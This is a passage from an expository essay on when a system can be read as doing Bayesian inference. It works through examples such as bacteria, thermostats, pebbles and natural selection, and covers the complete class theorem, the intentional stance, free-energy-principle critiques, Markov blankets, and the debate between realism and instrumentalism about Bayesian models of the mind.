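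An observer can infer the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. Suppose that swimming to a fresh spot finds food with probability 0.2, and that the agent must choose between two goals, finding food at most *r* times in ten such moves or finding it more than *r* times. With *r* = 1, the "at most" goal has a success probability of 0.38, so an optimal agent chooses "more than". With *r* = 2, that probability is 0.68, so it chooses "at most". Someone who saw only this switch could conclude that the probability of finding food is between about 0.16 and 0.26.

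Richens and colleagues prove that the error in recovering a transition probability *P* is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.2, δ = 0.2 and *n* = 101, this is 0.063. The agent has to be competent at goals with several steps. An agent that is optimal only at goals for the next step need only know which action is most likely to work, so its choices put no useful bound on the probabilities.

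They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as agents learned to handle deeper goals.

This result is stronger than fitting beliefs to behaviour, because the recovered model describes the real environment. But the agent sees the state of its environment, so it has nothing hidden to infer and needs no posterior. Richens and colleagues also do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan.

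*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act at random and cannot see the full state, provided δ is below ½. The goals still refer to the hidden states, though, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. In the proof, the agent chooses its first action carefully and then moves at random, which requires knowing the odds but not tracking the hidden state. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent might not need to know the underlying world at all. For example, if every state looked the same, it could be optimal without that knowledge.

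### How much does success show?

Successful regulation guarantees a reading in terms of possibilities, at least in systems without noise, but it does not guarantee a Bayesian one. Someone who knew how the thermostat's room works would know its exact temperature from the first switch onwards, because it is 20 when the heater comes on and then rises to 21, 22 and 23. The thermostat stays in the same state throughout that rise, so the Bayesian reading fails for the same reason as it did for the wire when food could move. The thermostat regulates the room perfectly, yet no exact Bayesian reading of it can use the real room as its model.

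How strongly a system's success supports a richer claim about it depends on whether a simpler system could have done as well. A thermostat without memory that heated below 22 degrees and stopped at 22 would also keep this room between 19 and 25. So the success of the thermostat with memory is not evidence that it needs its memory, let alone that the memory holds a posterior. The bacterium that has to wait for information about its food's value is different, because one that confused 0.16 with 0.02 would sometimes make the wrong choice.

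An organism's steady temperature or blood sugar is therefore weak evidence of a model by itself. Acting ahead of a disturbance it could not yet sense would be stronger evidence, because this requires internal states that keep time with the disturbance. But the heater that alternates with the weather also does this, and it uses no evidence once it is in step. To support the Bayesian form of the as-if claim, the organism's response would also have to vary with the strength of the evidence it had received.

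## If every system can be read as Bayesian, does the claim say anything?

A response that varies with the strength of the evidence looks Bayesian, but an observer who can choose any prior and any payoffs can make a great many responses look optimal, including some that nobody would call inference. Several theorems establish how many. If every response could be made to look optimal, calling a system Bayesian would tell us nothing about it.

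### Which rules are optimal for some prior?

The oldest of these results goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. It concerns decision rules, which specify an action for each observation. A rule's risk in a given state of the world is its average loss in that state. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it, so admissibility is defined without a prior.

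The bacterium with one receptor can follow any of four simple rules. As before, making the enzyme uses 1 unit and returns 4 if food is near. A cell misses a net gain of 3 units if it doesn't make the enzyme when food is near, and loses 1 unit if it makes the enzyme when food is absent.

| When the cell makes the enzyme | Average loss if food is near | Average loss if food is absent | Priors for which this rule is best |
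|---|---|---|---|
| never | 3 | 0 | below 0.11 |
| after a firing | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.11 to 0.54 |
| always | 0 | 1 | above 0.54 |
| after a silence | 2.4 | 0.7 | none |

Making the enzyme only after a silence is worse than making it only after a firing, whether or not food is near. No prior makes it the best rule, because a prior only sets the weights for averaging the two columns. Each of the other three rules is best for some range of priors.

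The complete class theorem generalises this pattern. If there are finitely many states and the losses are finite, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule, which minimises the average loss under some prior. Conversely, every Bayes rule whose prior gives each state positive probability is admissible. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) surveys the many versions of the theorem.

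The reason is geometric. We can plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its losses in the two states. A cell can also choose between two rules at random, which gives the points on the line segment between them, so the points fill a convex shape. The admissible rules lie along its lower left edge. At any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the prior. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) contains a version of this argument that also covers some problems with infinitely many states.

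So the direct connection from receptor to gene is a Bayes rule for any prior between 0.11 and 0.54, although nothing in it represents a probability. An observer who can also choose the losses can justify even the fourth rule by supposing that the enzyme helps only when food is absent.

The theorem excludes some behaviour if the losses are fixed. Suppose a cell makes the enzyme after 90% of firings and, by mistake, after 10% of silences. Its losses are 0.78 and 0.34, so the wire dominates it. Real cells make random errors in both directions, so few can be strictly admissible.

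How much the theorem excludes also depends on the problem. Suppose someone must decide whether to adopt a treatment after seeing a noisy estimate of its effect. According to *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023), the only rules normally worth considering adopt the treatment when the estimate exceeds some cut-off, because every other rule is dominated by one of these. But if even unlimited data would leave the effect uncertain, every rule becomes admissible. A cell whose receptor responds to something only loosely connected with food might face such a problem.

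With infinitely many states, an admissible rule need not be Bayes. Suppose a system estimates a quantity that could be any number from a single reading *x* with a variance of 1, and its loss is the squared error. With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance *K*, the Bayes estimate is *x* × *K*/(*K* + 1), which is 0.9*x* for *K* = 9 and 0.99*x* for *K* = 99. Simply reporting *x* is admissible, but no *K* gives exactly that estimate. It is only the limit of these Bayes rules as *K* grows, or the result of a "prior" spread evenly over the whole number line, which does not add up to 1. Limits of Bayes rules can also be inadmissible, as Charles Stein showed for estimates of several quantities at once.

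Duanmu and Roy restore the connection by allowing priors with infinitely small probabilities. With such priors, a rule is within an infinitesimal of being Bayes exactly when no other rule beats it by a fixed margin in every state. Broadening the definition of a prior therefore makes more behaviour count as Bayesian.

### Trading priors against losses

Even perfectly optimal behaviour does not reveal what a system believes, because a difference in the prior can be offset by a difference in the losses. Suppose a system must act as if one of two states holds. Observer A assumes it has equal priors and equal losses for the two possible mistakes. Observer B assumes priors of 0.9 and 0.1 but a nine times larger loss for missing the second state, and therefore predicts the same choices as Observer A.

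The system should act on the second state if

prior × loss for missing it × probability of the observation

is larger for the second state than for the first. For observer A, the first two factors multiply to 0.5 for each state. For observer B they multiply to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the first and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for the second. In both cases the two states are level, and only the probability of the observation decides.

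| How much likelier the observation is in the second state | Observer | Belief in the second state | Expected loss of acting on the first | Expected loss of acting on the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half as likely | A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| half as likely | B | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| four times as likely | A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| four times as likely | B | 0.31 | 2.77 | 0.69 |

The observers disagree widely about the beliefs but agree about every act. Moving any positive weight from the prior to the loss has the same result, which is why *Why the Decision Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference* (2012) describes the two as "perfect substitutes". Separating the prior from the loss requires experiments that change one while holding the other fixed.

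### A goal for every system

Wald's theorem takes the possible states of the world as given. McGregor and colleagues let the observer choose those too. They describe a system only by its outward behaviour, meaning the probability of each output given what has happened so far. The observer chooses an event that counts as success for the system and an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. The reading is permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to achieve success at least once in that environment.

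Every system can be read as Bayesian, because the observer can attribute to it an environment in which nothing it does affects its success and all behaviour is therefore equally good.

A stricter test would require a reading under which the system's behaviour is the *only* optimal one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that such a reading exists exactly when the system is deterministic. Random behaviour cannot be uniquely optimal because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, each of which would do just as well. For a deterministic system, the observer can attribute a belief in an environment that rewards only what the system does. Suppose we attribute to the wire the belief that each step brings a 50% chance of success as long as it has made the enzyme after every firing and never after a silence, and that a single departure from this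 rule rules out any later success. Under that belief, a cell that keeps to the rule eventually succeeds with probability 1, whereas a cell that first departs from it at the fourth step has only three chances and succeeds with probability 7/8.

Optimal behaviour also involves a form of Bayesian updating. If a system's behaviour is optimal for an attributed environment now, its behaviour after the next step is optimal for an updated version of that environment. But the update conditions both on what the system has sensed and on the system not having succeeded yet, even if it has.

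An example from McGregor and colleagues shows why. At the first step, a system succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. It cannot sense which one it is in. At the second step, action A succeeds in X and action B succeeds in Y. Since one success is enough, the system should choose B, which raises its overall chance of success from 0.9 to 1. Ordinary updating gives a belief of 0.9 in X, which would favour A. Conditioning on not having succeeded yet makes Y certain, which favours B.

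The observer can also keep ordinary updating and instead change the goal so that success can happen only once. The belief in X is then 0.9, but the system has nothing left to gain there, so it still chooses B. The same choice therefore fits both a belief of 0.9 in X and complete certainty in Y.

Limited memory can break this guarantee. Imagine a driver who must turn off at the second of two identical junctions but cannot remember whether one has already gone by. The driver's best strategy is to turn off at each junction with probability 1/2, which succeeds one time in four. If the driver updated properly, then after driving straight on once they would be certain that the next junction was the second, and the best action there would be to turn off. Under the best strategy, however, the driver still turns off there only half the time. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this problem to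 show that their updating rule can fail for the best strategy available to a system with limited memory. Cells have limited memory, so it is less certain than the general theorem suggests that they can be read as updating properly.

### Pebbles

The free energy principle faces a similar charge. Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Markov Blanket Trick*, argue that it is only a way to extend Bayesian inference to every domain by drawing a Markov blanket around things. They also argue that active inference, the principle's account of perception and action, presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. In reply, *One person's modus ponens* (2022) accepts that their argument is valid but rejects one premise and points to newer work on the principle.

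The usual test case is a pebble. *Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) draws the pebble's Markov blanket by treating the molecules on its surface as sensory states, those just beneath as active states, and the rest as internal states. The active states have a role because the pebble affects its surroundings, for instance by releasing heat.

The steady-state theorem applies even to the pebble. The water, the pebble's surface and its core can be modelled as a chain in which each exchanges heat only with its neighbours. Reversing the signs of the off-diagonal entries in the earlier three-variable precision matrix gives a matrix that describes the temperatures in such a chain. When the surface temperature differs from its average by *b*, the water and core temperatures each differ from theirs by *b*/2 on average. The synchronisation map therefore exists, and the core's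 average temperature for a given surface temperature encodes the exact posterior for the temperature of the water.

The pebble may even fit the steady-state theorem better than a bacterium does, because its heat exchange is close to the symmetric coupling that Aguilera and colleagues found most favourable to exact blankets. So the critics seem to be right that satisfying the theorem is no sign of anything we would call perception.

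### Natural selection as Bayes' rule

Suppose 20 of 100 microbes carry a genetic variant and leave 8 surviving offspring each, while the other 80 leave 3 each. The next generation has 160 microbes with the variant and 240 without it, so the variant's share rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The calculation is the same as in the bacterium's inference after its receptor fired, with 8 and 3 in place of 0.8 and 0.3.

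The replicator equation, a standard model of selection, gives the new share of each type as

old share × fitness / average fitness.

This is Bayes' rule if we read the old share as a prior, fitness as a likelihood and average fitness as the total probability of the evidence. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) reports that Marc Harper and Cosma Shalizi noticed the identity independently in 2009. *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (Campbell, 2016) concludes that natural selection literally is Bayesian inference, because any process that involves a Bayesian update is Bayesian inference by definition.

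That definition is too broad. If we put $200 in an investment that grows eightfold and $800 in one that grows threefold, the first investment's share of the total also goes from 0.2 to 0.4. Anything that grows in proportion to its size obeys the same equation once we look at shares of the total. Both *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) and *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) make clear that Bayesian updating is only a special case of the replicator equation. In a real population, a variant's fitness may depend on how common it is. If the variant above thrived only while rare, reading its growth as Bayesian would require a likelihood that changed with the prior, which Bayes' rule does not allow.

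Iacovacci adds that the analogy fails once there is mutation, but this objection looks weaker. Suppose the variant's share is 0.4 after selection, 60% of its offspring keep the variant, and 10% of the others' offspring acquire it. Its share after mutation is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30, which is again the bacterium's belief, this time about food that moves. Mutation corresponds to the model of how the world changes, so selection and mutation together have the form of Bayesian filtering. Iacovacci himself notes that mutation matches the prediction step of a hidden Markov model, a standard model of a changing hidden state.

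Chance is a bigger problem. If only ten offspring survive, picked at random, the variant's share has a standard deviation of about 0.15 around a mean of 0.4. The "belief" then changes without any evidence, as happened when noise disturbed the bacterium's protein.

*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) still makes the strong claim. It contrasts models in which the players in an evolutionary game update beliefs with its own model, in which the replicator equation performs the update. Players who update beliefs can be wrong about their opponents, but when the replicator equation does the updating, it is unclear what the population's shares are probabilities of. One correct answer is that, if we pick an offspring at random, its parent carried the variant with probability 0.4. But this is a fact about ancestry, and we can explain it without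 crediting the population with a belief.

### Does the reading predict anything?

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes the view that being interpretable as having beliefs is enough for having them from views that add further conditions. Dennett adds the condition that attributing beliefs and desires must explain the thing better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact, which excludes many of these cases. In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", he argued that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing it bit by bit. The belief that the wire must do exactly what it does fails this test, because it has to contain the complete list of the wire's behaviour and so can't be shorter than that list.

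McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory lacks such a condition. It determines which readings are consistent, and cannot rank them.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's condition into a calculation. It describes a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal in an environment. Each description gives a probability for the observed behaviour, and Bayes' rule then gives the observer's probability that the system is an agent. The paper's informal examples include a falling stone, where Newton's laws explain the parabolic path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is borderline because its rule and its goal are about equally short. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than its huge list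 of numbers.

Their formulas also show that the result depends on which goals the observer allows for. Their test world is a grid with four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and on what is in front of it, while an agent heads for one of the balloons and sometimes errs. Suppose the system takes ten steps in a straight line over empty cells towards one balloon, with the other three behind it. The formulas give these moves a probability of about 1/44 for an agent and 1/286 for a device, so the system is an agent with probability 0.87. If the observer had allowed for 40 balloons, with 39 of them behind the system, the same moves would give a probability of only about 0.4, because the prior for agents would be spread over ten times as many goals.

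Using a universal prior over all computer programs does not remove this dependence. A device program can contain a general planner with the goal filled in, so describing any agent as a device lengthens the description by at most the fixed length of the planner. If the observer also penalises computing time, everything may instead look like an agent, because the penalty does not count the time agents spend planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest handicapping agents to compensate. They present their definition as relative to an observer, and according to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), they tested it only in small grid worlds.

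MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. If cheese is to a mouse's left or right, a mouse that always goes towards it scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. Unlike the consistency equation, this measure includes what the system affects, so a system scores zero for any goal it cannot influence. It therefore distinguishes the thermostat from the needle that swings with the temperature. However, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since the same goal predicts its behaviour just as well.

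Some critics think that success at prediction does not show that a goal or belief is really there. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that several intentional readings can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, so none of them reveals an objective property. It also notes that biologists have explained the goal-directed behaviour of flatworms, bacteria and regenerating tissue by mechanisms alone. This is a good objection to a literal reading, but it is much less damaging to the instrumental one, which needs only a description that saves work.

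The pebble fails Dennett's test. To interpret its core temperature as encoding beliefs, an observer first needs the joint distribution of the water, surface and core temperatures. That distribution is already enough to predict everything the Bayesian reading predicts.

### Is being alive the missing condition?

Another reply reserves the interesting kind of inference for living things. In 2007, Friston and Klaas Stephan distinguished a plant, which constantly exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, from a stone, which is largely at equilibrium. But many non-living systems also keep themselves away from equilibrium. Friston later proposed a measure of how much a system's internal states vary, which is low for inert things. Van Es and Kirchhoff object that this makes the difference between living and non-living things only one of degree. A single pebble may score low, but a shingle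 beach also has a boundary and keeps its form while waves and weather rearrange it, and its score grows with its size.

Kirchhoff, Friston and others proposed in 2018 to separate "mere" active inference, which covers pebbles and coupled pendulums, from "adaptive" active inference, in which a system can change how it interacts with its environment. The adaptive category does not obviously exclude the thermostat in a car engine, where a plug of wax expands when hot and opens a valve, changing the flow of the coolant that heats it. If the wax is excluded because it doesn't do this to preserve itself, then the distinction depends on self-preservation, and we need an account of that.

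Enactivists use a criterion they call autonomy. A system is autonomous if its processes form a network in which each process enables at least one other and is enabled by at least one other, and if each would stop without this support. In a cell, metabolism builds the membrane, the membrane makes controlled exchange with the surroundings possible, and the exchange feeds metabolism. van Es and Kirchhoff find no such loop in a pebble. Flowing water moves it and other stones grind it down, but the grinding does not support the processes that cause it.

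They then try to express autonomy in the language of the free energy principle, with mixed results. A group of Markov blankets within a larger one captures how a cell forms a unit, but a shingle beach has the same structure. Enabling runs in one direction, whereas coupling under the principle is mutual, and two coupled processes may just as easily disrupt each other. Their translation also implies that if one process fails, it will eventually cause all the others to fail, but real networks often have backups.

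Autonomy is a reasonable criterion for life, but it doesn't seem to be the right one for inference. A candle flame appears to satisfy the definition, since its heat vaporises wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces the heat. Friston's view in 2013 was that a flame has no Markov blanket, so it would be autonomous without a boundary, unlike the pebble, which has a boundary but isn't autonomous. A computer running a Kalman filter is not autonomous, yet it has one of the clearest Bayesian readings. Enactivists can accept this, since many of them deny that cognition is inference, but it means that requiring autonomy would not make the as-if claim more informative.

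### What a reading has to rule out

A Bayesian reading tells us something if the system could easily have behaved in a way that no such reading fits. We can count how many of the possible behaviors are like this. Suppose an experimenter places a cell in several backgrounds that differ in how common food is, and presents several signals in each. The observer can freely choose a prior for each background, how strong the evidence from each signal is, and a single set of payoffs for all backgrounds and signals.

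No choice works if the cell responds to signal 1 but not signal 2 in one background, and to signal 2 but not signal 1 in another, because signal 1 would then have to be both stronger and weaker evidence than signal 2.

| Signals × backgrounds | Possible patterns of response | Patterns that some Bayesian reading fits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 × 3 | 512 | 230 |
| 4 × 4 | 65,536 | 6,902 |
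| 10 × 10 | about 10³⁰ | about 9 × 10¹⁵ |

The claim that the cell is Bayesian is almost empty in the smallest experiment, but in the largest, fewer than one pattern in 10¹⁴ fits it. The objection that the claim is empty therefore holds when a Bayesian reading covers a few responses with everything left free, but not when it has to cover many conditions with the same few numbers.

Fitting is not sufficient, though. A wire that responds to five of the ten signals and ignores the background also fits the largest table, but a list of those five signals describes it completely, so the priors in the Bayesian reading would add nothing to that description. The priors begin to add something when the cell responds to weaker signals in backgrounds where food is common, and they add more if the observer has to use the measured frequency of food in each background instead of choosing the priors to fit.

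The same applies to readings of internal states. We can't use the doorstop's single belief to predict what it will do. But reading a protein level as a belief can yield predictions if the level moves up or down by the right amount after each of many different sequences of signals, because one conversion from levels to beliefs has to work for all of them.

More than one reading of the same system can pass these tests. For example, the two rival readings of the machine that stores heads minus tails are equally economical. Because both describe the same behaviour, their rivalry doesn't weaken the claim that the machine behaves as if it were updating beliefs, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say which beliefs the machine has.

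## What would it take for the inference to be literal?

Saying which beliefs the coin-counting machine has, and not merely that it behaves as if it were updating some, is a literal claim about what happens inside it. Philosophers have debated such claims mostly about brains, where Bayesian models have had most of their success.

### Three levels of explanation

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why its solution is a good one. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

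Take the bacterium whose receptor has just fired. At the computational level, the right answer is that food is near with probability 0.4. Several algorithms produce it:

- Multiply the prior by the likelihoods and divide, as in 0.16 / 0.40.
- Store the logarithm of the odds on food, which starts at −1.39, and add 0.98 for the firing. The result, −0.41, corresponds to a probability of 0.4.
- Imagine 1,000 occasions, 200 of them with food. The receptor fires on 160 of those 200 and on 240 of the other 800. Keep the 400 occasions with a firing and work out the share that have food.
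- Look up "firing" in a table with two entries, 0.4 and 0.07.

The literal reading is a claim about the algorithmic level, meaning the procedure a cell uses. The same procedure could run on proteins, a silicon chip or paper. A cell that divides, adds logarithms or samples uses a prior and a likelihood to reach its answer, whereas a cell with a lookup table uses neither. All of these procedures give the same answer, so showing that a cell gets the right answer does not show which one it uses.

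### The argument from success

This gap is the main reason for instrumentalism. Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès argued in 2012 that, on the evidence then available, Bayesian models in neuroscience did not explain mechanisms, and that researchers should treat them as tools for predicting and systematising how people perform in perceptual tasks. They accepted that we could learn that the brain is a Bayesian machine if the models also predicted features of the neural mechanisms.

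The philosopher Michael Rescorla argues in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2025) that we already have good reason to think the inference is literal. When a theory explains a lot, he argues, that is a reason to think it is at least approximately true. The success of physics is a reason to believe in subatomic particles, and he sees no good reason to treat Bayesian psychology differently. On his view, if a Bayesian model of perception succeeds, we should believe that the mind has priors roughly like those in the model, that they combine with sensory input to cause a posterior, and that the posterior causes what we see.

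One of Rescorla's examples is a model of how people keep track of their position from visual motion. The model assumes a prior that favours slow speeds. People who underestimate their speed think they have travelled less far than they have, so they overshoot their target. When the visual signal is poor, the prior has more influence, and the model correctly predicts that they overshoot further. Rescorla has also argued that many Bayesian models explain more than their non-Bayesian alternatives, though he accepts that Bayesian models vary widely in quality.

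The philosopher Ned Block replies that natural selection acts on behaviour, whether or not the behaviour comes from representing probabilities. He cites an experiment in which researchers divided the roots of pea plants between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, constant in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when nutrients were plentiful, and more in the variable pot when nutrients were scarce. This is optimal under expected utility theory, given a suitable utility function. Since plants have no nervous system, Block thinks they do this without representing uncertainty, and he suspects that our perceptual systems might also work without representing it.

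Rescorla agrees about the plants. Their roots respond to an objective fact, how much the nutrients in the pots vary, and something can be sensitive to a frequency without having any degree of belief about it. But he denies that perception is similar. Nobody has proposed a prior and a likelihood for pea roots or used them to predict anything new, whereas a single Bayesian model of motion perception explains many different illusions.

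This is a good answer about peas. It is a weaker answer to Block's general point, because Rescorla accepts that a system could simulate Bayesian inference with a look-up table or by learning from rewards. He says that any successful theory faces the possibility that the world only behaves as if the theory were true, and that this doesn't stop us believing in particles. But no one can point to a world without particles that gives the same data, whereas researchers have used rewards alone to train systems that mimic some kinds of approximate Bayesian inference.

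Rescorla also sees no reason why evolution should favor simulating Bayesian inference over performing it. Which one it favors may depend on how much conditions vary. In a constant environment, a table with two entries takes fewer resources than any calculation. But a cell that had to cope with ten different frequencies of food and ten levels of receptor noise would need 200 entries, a pair for each of the 100 combinations. Storing the frequencies and noise levels separately would take 20 numbers and a rule for combining them.

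### Believing a model and locating it

In *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, Williams and Drayson (2023) think that this debate conflates two questions. One is whether a model describes only the relation between a system's inputs and outputs (a "black-box" model) or also the mechanism between them. The other is whether we should believe the model or use it only as a tool. Philosophers tend to assume that black-box models are only tools, and that anyone who believes a Bayesian model must believe in a Bayesian mechanism.

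Williams and Drayson give cicadas as a counterexample. Some cicadas have life cycles that last a prime number of years, and the best explanation is that prime cycles coincide less often with the life cycles of other species. We can believe this explanation without thinking that any cicada does arithmetic. The same applies to the wire from receptor to gene, which we can put in the place of their perceptual examples:

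| | Believe the model | Only use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model of inputs and outputs | The wire pays off because food is near 40% of the time after a firing | Bayes' rule is a handy way to predict what the cell will do |
| Model of the mechanism | The cell combines a prior with a likelihood | Treating the cell as combining them helps us to organise data |

Only the bottom left entry is the literal reading. The top left entry is true of the wire in the right environment and explains why such a wire might evolve. So Williams and Drayson are right that a black-box model can be more than a tool, but believing such a model gives us no more reason to think the inference is literal.

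They also reject the argument that Bayesian models cannot be true because exact Bayesian inference would take too much computation. Realists only need the models to be approximately true, and a brain could run a tractable approximation.

### What researchers write

Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, tried to measure how literally Bayesian cognitive scientists take their models. They collected 6,858 quotations from 210 articles published between 1983 and 2025, and had three language models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview) score each one on a scale with seven bands. A score near 0 meant treating Bayesian models purely as tools, and a score near 100 meant treating them as descriptions of mental or neural mechanisms.

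About 68% of the quotations fell in the second-lowest band, from 11 to 27, which the study calls "weak realist". The name is misleading, because the scoring guide defines this band as the view that current evidence is against realism and that the models are better understood as tools. The band also includes sentences that only describe or apply a model. The typical quotation is therefore closer to instrumentalism than to realism. Articles on perception and movement were more realist on average (39.2) than articles on higher cognition (30.4), but both averages are below the midpoint.

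Only three articles kept to one band, and 59.5% used four or more. Authors may well describe a model as a tool in one paragraph and as something neurons do in another. But some of the spread is probably noise. An article supplied about 33 quotations on average, and any two of the language models put about one quotation in five into different bands, so a few mislabeled quotations could easily widen an article's range.

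Another reason for caution is that Kucuk and colleagues could not measure how well human experts agree with one another, because a single expert labelled the 251 quotations used as the standard. The models also barely agreed with one another in the three middle bands (0.14, where 1 is perfect). They scored a quotation about whether neurons "must represent probability distributions" at 85, 36 and 81. The difference between fields is more robust, as it stays between 8.5 and 9.0 whichever model is left out. But this check would not detect a bias that all three models might share, such as reading any mention of neurons as realist.

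### Exact, or true of an idealised brain?

One can also believe a model while thinking that parts of it are false, as when physicists assume frictionless planes and biologists assume infinite populations. In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argues that Bayesian models of the mind are idealisations of the same kind. He thinks that "representation" and "computation" have no counterpart in the brain, but that models using these terms can still help science reach an approximately true account of it. So Kirchhoff is a scientific realist who rejects the literal reading.

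In his response, *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston explains that "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence between a system's dynamics and inference under a generative model, which "lends itself to multiple interpretations". He says this equivalence need not be an approximation. An astronomer can describe the moon's motion exactly by treating it as a sphere with a position and a velocity, although someone landing there would need to know about the craters. Similarly, he says, one can describe neural dynamics exactly as inference at the scale of whole populations of neurons.

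Kirchhoff, in *Response to Karl Friston*, accepts the point about scale but says that the description of the moon is exact only if we place it in a theoretical vacuum. He compares the free energy principle to Galileo's law of equal heights, under which a ball rolling down one side of a U-shaped track reaches the same height on the other. Real balls lose height to friction and air resistance, so the law holds exactly only in an idealised model. Kirchhoff doesn't mean the comparison as a criticism.

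Kirchhoff seems right about the moon, because its slightly irregular shape has only small effects on its orbit. Idealisation is also less of a threat when we can measure how far reality is from the ideal. Galileo's ball rises closer to its starting height as the track gets smoother. Similarly, the beliefs of the three-variable system from the steady-state theorem get closer to the posterior as its internal state fluctuates less.

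But this dispute does not decide whether the inference is literal. The steady-state theorem holds exactly for a pebble whose temperatures follow the right normal distribution, so if an exact mathematical equivalence were enough for literal inference, the pebble would literally infer the temperature of the water.

### Does a new description add meaning?

A reader's comment under Kirchhoff's reply makes a more basic objection. Galileo still has a physical system when he leaves out friction, but describing neural activity as inference adds something of a different kind, because inferences are *about* something and can be correct or incorrect. According to the comment, no change of scale can turn neural activity into inference. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on Kirchhoff's introduction to the book, makes a similar point with a parody theory in which people form friendships by magnetic attraction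 and communities minimise "social-magnetic energy".

The objection works only against claims that merely redescribe a process as inference. The pebble's core does the same thing whether or not we call its temperature a belief. If the objection ruled out inference in every physical process, it would also rule it out in a computer running a Kalman filter. But most people would say that the computer really does calculate a posterior, so something must distinguish it from the pebble.

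A common suggestion is that a state's meaning depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, hold that an internal model represents the world by having a similar structure that the organism can exploit. The lines on a street map, for example, stand in roughly the same relations as the streets, and a walker can use them to choose where to turn. The pebble's core may have a structure similar to something in the water, but the pebble doesn't use that similarity for anything.

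### Two kinds of blanket

The same dispute arises over Markov blankets. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that the term covers two different things. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a set of variables in a statistical model. Once you know their values, the rest of the model gives you no further information about the variable you are interested in. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. They think that Markov blankets began as a modelling device and that the free energy literature came to treat them as real boundaries.

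Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spine make the leg kick, and they fire either because a doctor's hammer has hit the knee or because the brain has sent a command. Suppose each of these happens one time in ten, independently, and either is enough to make the neurons fire. If we know that the neurons fired, the probability of a command is 0.1 / 0.19, or 0.53. If we then learn that the hammer hit the knee, the probability of a command falls back to 0.1. The hammer therefore carries information about the command, so the command's Markov blanket has to include the hammer, even though few people would count it as part of the patient's boundary.

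The blanket also depends on how detailed the model is. If we add the signal from the stretched tendon, which comes between the hammer and the neurons, it replaces the hammer in the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues find similar choices in Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup". Friston labelled the eight most densely coupled particles as internal, and identified the blanket from the electrochemical forces between particles, ignoring the Newtonian ones. A different threshold for what counts as a coupling would have given a different boundary.

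Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the free energy literature has three options. A literalist says that the world really is a network of variables with blankets, which requires a metaphysical argument. A realist says that blankets represent real boundaries, but needs a reason for choosing one model over another, and that reason will provide most of the justification for the boundaries. An instrumentalist treats blankets as useful for modelling, which they call "less problematic but also less interesting". Colombo (2022), in *Nothing but a useful tool?*, thinks that the literalist and the realist can both reply, and that instrumentalism is more contentious than Bruineberg and colleagues suggest.

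Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that both kinds of blanket are Markov blankets in different mathematical settings, just as 1 is the same number among the whole numbers, where it has a next number, and among the real numbers, where it has none. He adds that the free energy principle is physics, not metaphysics, and is compatible with treating all scientific models as useful fictions. This answers the mathematical complaint but concedes a good deal, because in 2019 Ramstead and his co-authors had written that "the claims we are making about the boundaries of cognitive systems are ontological". He now says they meant to build scientific models of boundaries, not to find the boundaries by mathematics.

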